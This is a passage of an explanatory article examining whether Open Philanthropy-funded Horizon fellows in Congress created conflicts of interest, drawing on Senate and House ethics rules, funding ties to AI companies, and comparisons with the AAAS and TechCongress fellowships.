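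The last article of the year, *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, appeared on 30 December and also circulated under the title *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. It doesn't name Horizon, but it repeats that Open Philanthropy was funding AI and biosecurity staff in the offices of all three senators working with Schumer. It also reports that Rounds's office had two outside-funded AI staffers, presumably one from Horizon and one from AAAS.

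Bordelon went further here than in October. He described effective altruists pressing their views on lawmakers from "newfound perches" on Capitol Hill, assuming that the staff Open Philanthropy paid for were effective altruists. Some no doubt were, but taking money from a foundation is weak evidence of sharing its philosophy, and he did not say in the article what any of the congressional fellows believed. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that the network was skewing the debate, several of them anonymously because they feared losing funding. Their fear should be taken seriously as evidence of Open Philanthropy's power over the field, but their testimony is only second-hand evidence of what happened inside Senate offices.

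The same article also contains signs that the influence was limited. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, had heard that the movement was "having trouble getting through" because people found its members arrogant and out of touch. Rounds said the thought of AI-assisted biological warfare kept him up at night, a worry Open Philanthropy shares. But he was unwilling to significantly slow American AI companies while Chinese ones raced ahead. If the fellow was placed in his office to persuade him to support strict regulation, the placement had not achieved that by December.

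Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that experts disagreed about catastrophic risk and that people should weigh the arguments rather than dismiss them. He pointed out that people had also called the foundation's work on pandemics speculative before COVID.

By 2024 Senator Ted Cruz was making the accusation in official letters to federal agencies. He wrote that large AI companies were shaping the Biden administration's policy "from the inside" through outside-funded fellows, and named Moskovitz. Cruz treated a foundation whose main donor had invested in an AI company as if it were the AI industry. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, which reported on the letters, was more careful. It said that the ties of two officials who had come from CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors had dictated their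 opinions.

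## Is it a conflict of interest for a donor to pay congressional AI staff?

A donor paying congressional AI staff can be a conflict of interest under the Senate's rules. Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where the organisation funding them has policy interests, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. The Senate already has a very similar rule. Whether Horizon's fellows broke it depends on who counts as their funder and what counts as an interest, and the Senate's published summary of the rule defines neither.

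### What the rules require

Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows in Congress and the agencies, and the Washington Examiner repeated this in 2025. For Congress, this is almost certainly wrong. The act covers staff exchanges involving a "Federal agency". The definition in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* includes executive agencies, the courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, the Botanic Garden and the Congressional Budget Office, but doesn't mention House or Senate offices. The government's personnel office can add "similar" legislative agencies, but a senator's office has little in common with those listed. The act could still cover fellows in federal agencies, if Horizon is one of the nonprofits it allows to take part.

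Congressional fellows come under ethics rules instead. Both chambers bar members from using private money or free labour for official work, but make an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow. In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship qualifies.

The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* also bars a fellow whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" from working on issues related to that funder's interest. Fellows must avoid the appearance of a conflict too. A question-and-answer passage on the same page leaves out "primarily" and applies the ban to programmes funded by any outside entity. After 90 days of full-time work, a fellow has to accept the Senate's code of conduct in writing, using the committee's *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct*.

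In the House, a fellow should not have duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, apart from what the fellow learns. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. This is allowed as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. The manual says the House technically can't enforce its rules against people who are not its employees, so the member may be held responsible for what a fellow does.

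Good Ventures had supplied nearly all of Horizon's launch money, so it would be natural to treat Moskovitz and Tuna as the main funders. Horizon could answer, however, that it paid the fellows itself.

Whether the fellowships created a conflict depends on what counts as an "interest." If the word covers any subject a foundation cares about, a Horizon fellow working on AI in the Senate had a conflict from the first day. But by that definition a fellow paid by a health charity couldn't work on health, and many fellowships would be pointless. If the word covers only money, the question is whether the donors stood to gain from AI legislation. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported that anybody had asked an ethics committee to rule on the matter.

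### Could the donors gain financially?

The clearest financial tie was to the AI company Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021 from a group of investors that included Moskovitz. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

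The links to OpenAI were looser. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. OpenAI and Asana also shared a board member. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor.

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, called it "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were after money. He said the OpenAI payment was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

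This is a good answer to a charge of greed, but Stretton objected to the position the fellows were in, whatever the donors' motives. If Anthropic did well, Moskovitz would have more to give away and Open Philanthropy would have more influence. So the Anthropic investment created a conflict for any fellow working on rules for advanced AI. The OpenAI grant alone did not create a financial conflict.

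Stretton's claim that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" was weaker. Horizon is not an AI company, and only one of its 2023 congressional fellows is known to have come straight from one. Asked about this revolving door, Zwetsloot said that some former employees were quite critical of the AI companies because of what they had seen there. That is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular fellow.

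The Senate's financial disclosure rules would not have helped much either. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Guide for Administrators* (2021), fellows had to file a disclosure report only if they earned at least $132,552, and the threshold has since risen. A Horizon fellow's base pay was $105,000. The public therefore had no routine way to check whether a fellow who came from an AI company still owned shares in it.

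### Was the money's origin clear enough?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to paying the fellows through Horizon. To him, the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using "some ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to fund foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

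Horizon publicly lists its fellows on its website. Levine said Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role" in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the fellowship.

But in 2023, someone could learn from a list of fellows that a Senate aide was a Horizon fellow without learning who had funded Horizon.

The Senate's paperwork has the same gap. Senators must report who pays each outside-funded fellow, and how much, soon after the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) requires the name of the "sponsoring service or organization". A senator could fill it in correctly by writing "Horizon", or the name of a partner organisation if it paid the salary, without naming the donor.

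Senators have not always disclosed who pays their fellows. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* examined all 2,014 Senate forms on fellows that were on file in April 2016. About 27% did not give the source of the fellow's pay, and some senators with fellows had not filed the forms. One form listed the University of California as a fellow's funder, although he had come from a nuclear weapons laboratory that the university managed.

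Anyone who wanted to read the forms had to visit a Senate office. The House kept no such records, so unless its practice had changed by 2023, there was no official record of who was paying the fellow at the House Science Committee.

Skaggs's comparison with AIPAC fits the route the money took better than it fits the control over the fellows. AIPAC lobbies for particular policies, while Horizon says it takes no positions and leaves the fellows' work to the host office. Even so, many people would object if AIPAC paid for foreign policy staff through a foundation that took no positions.

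Horizon's donors are still hard to trace. Grantable lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust among the grants to Horizon recorded between 2022 and 2024. The trust manages donor-advised funds, which let people give to a charity without being named in public filings. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors "span the ideological spectrum", but outsiders can't check that for money given through such funds.

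### Would catastrophic risk crowd out everything else?

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, worried that Congress would neglect the harm AI systems were already doing by spreading misinformation, treating people unfairly and weakening privacy and copyright. She thought a focus on existential dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress had so little time for technology that researchers would "get one shot" before it stopped paying attention. If so, time spent on distant risks would leave less for present ones.

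RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could and should discuss both. Levine said that Open Philanthropy funded many people working on AI policy who didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe.

Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), so neither side had won the law it wanted. But Congress was still paying attention. By that June, members had before them a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for the most advanced models and a bill to make chatbots verify their users' ages, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reported. Venkatasubramanian was probably too pessimistic in thinking Congress would have only a single shot at AI. He could still be right that the argument over catastrophe delayed action on bias and privacy, but any such delay is hard to separate from Congress's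 general slowness.

Levine rejected Raji's argument that licensing would entrench the biggest companies. He said rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while start-ups building less dangerous systems would avoid the rules and gain an advantage.

They were talking about different start-ups. A small company that makes software for reading X-rays would be better off under the rules Levine described, but one that wants to build a rival to ChatGPT would need the licence, and Levine's reply doesn't apply to it. The effect on start-ups would therefore depend largely on where Congress set the threshold for needing a licence.

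The big AI companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Licensing would therefore have been an odd way for Moskovitz to increase the value of his Anthropic shares.

### Did the programme select people who agreed with its funder?

A donor doesn't need to instruct fellows if it selects people who already share its views. But Open Philanthropy's 2021 call accepted people with relevant expertise even if they had no interest in the long-term effects of technology, so a machine learning specialist who thought catastrophe very unlikely could still qualify.

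The August 2022 Google document that Politico found was narrower because it mentioned candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included this wording.

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. This is compatible with the 2022 wording, because someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and think they are exaggerated. But most people who share a foundation's interest in a danger presumably think it is worth worrying about. Applicants also had to explain their motives in writing, and they knew who was asking. There is no evidence that anyone rejected sceptics, but even without a test of belief, the selectors could have ended up with many people who shared the foundation's concerns.

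Self-selection of this kind can continue without such wording. Horizon's current advert, which Binghamton University reposted, asks for people who want to work on the hardest problems in technology policy, but effective altruism's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks".

Horizon's policy on donors doesn't deal with this problem. Zwetsloot said Horizon turns down money from donors who seem to want to influence "specific policy outcomes". That would rule out a donor who wanted fellows to promote a particular licensing bill, but not one who wanted more people in government to take catastrophic risk seriously. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call came close to describing such a donor when it listed managing the long-term effects of technology among its top priorities.

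A person close to Horizon who had socialised with the fellows told the Washington Examiner that their views on effective altruism varied widely and that some were sceptical. The newspaper added that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and overly burdensome regulation. The essays are better evidence than the anonymous source's account, but neither shows how common such views were in 2023.

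### How other fellowships compare

Both Zwetsloot and Levine answered the criticism by pointing to AAAS and TechCongress. The three organisations got their money from quite different places.

| Fellowship | Main sources of money in 2023 | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Good Ventures' launch grant and newer donors | Its main donor had invested in Anthropic |
| AAAS, six AI fellows | Foundations, nonprofits and individuals, with about 35% from companies | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia contributed directly |
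| AAAS, other fellows | Mostly the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits | None of those five companies contributed that year |
| TechCongress | Foundations such as Knight and Ford | No corporate money for the previous two years |

The AAAS programme for AI fellows had the most direct financial conflict, because the companies funding it would have to obey the AI laws. Bordelon reported that Stretton criticised it too, comparing it to a big bank paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Yet it may fit the wording of the Senate rule better than Horizon did, because the industry's 35% share did not make the funding "primarily" industry money, whereas Horizon's launch money came almost entirely from one couple.

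Horizon wasn't alone in recruiting from technology companies either. The six AAAS fellows' previous employers included Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to Akin Gump.

TechCongress is the more awkward comparison for Horizon, because it supplied Congress with AI staff without taking corporate money or recruiting around a particular technology. Its founder, Travis Moore, said it looked for people with a general interest in technology policy and saw it as a "red flag" if an applicant only wanted to work on AI. *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) lists nine TechCongress fellows, four of them with AI in their portfolios, including one at the House Science Committee. But TechCongress was not entirely separate from Horizon, which gave money to both TechCongress and AAAS that year.

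Moore also made the best argument for having fellows. As a congressional aide, he once had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill, found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions, and ended up asking a big technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He thinks fellows who understand technology make it easier for Congress to resist the industry.

Companies can reach congressional staff without paying their salaries. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

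Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that he sees privately funded fellowships as broadly positive, but asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire itself. Congress used to have an Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it in the 1990s. A modern equivalent would cost about $100 million a year, according to one estimate. Funding one would remove the conflict of interest, but Kosar doubts that Congress wants to.

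### What would show that a fellow changed a bill?

POGO's investigation gives an idea of what good evidence would look like. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, paid for a fellow in Senator Robert Casey's office in 2014 and 2015. In a report on his work there, the fellow described trying to get parts of Casey's bill on clean-vehicle fuelling into larger legislation. IEEE-USA had already published recommendations very similar to the bill. The public could therefore compare the fellow's own account and the bill with the funder's earlier position.

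Even this doesn't prove that the fellow changed Senator Casey's mind, since he may have wanted the bill anyway. In another case, a senator publicly thanked a fellow from a nuclear weapons laboratory for her work on an energy bill. POGO admitted that it couldn't tell whether the fellow had worked on the parts that affected the laboratory.

The Washington Examiner's 2025 report on Horizon has less evidence. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act that August to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support restricting chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks, and Banks could have proposed the bill without a fellow suggesting it.

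Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow helped shape the bill. Horizon told the newspaper that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". The fellow probably belonged to a later cohort, because anyone who started in the summer of 2023 would have reached the two-year limit by the time Banks introduced the bill.

No published draft, email or first-hand account connects a 2023 fellow to a particular provision. The case most worth investigating is still Senator Blumenthal's licensing plan, as his office would not say whether its fellow was working on it. Drafts from before and after the fellow arrived would help, as would a record of Blumenthal's earlier views on licensing. But Altman and senior RAND staff also recommended licensing to Congress that year, so even a draft in the fellow's own words would not show who persuaded the senator.
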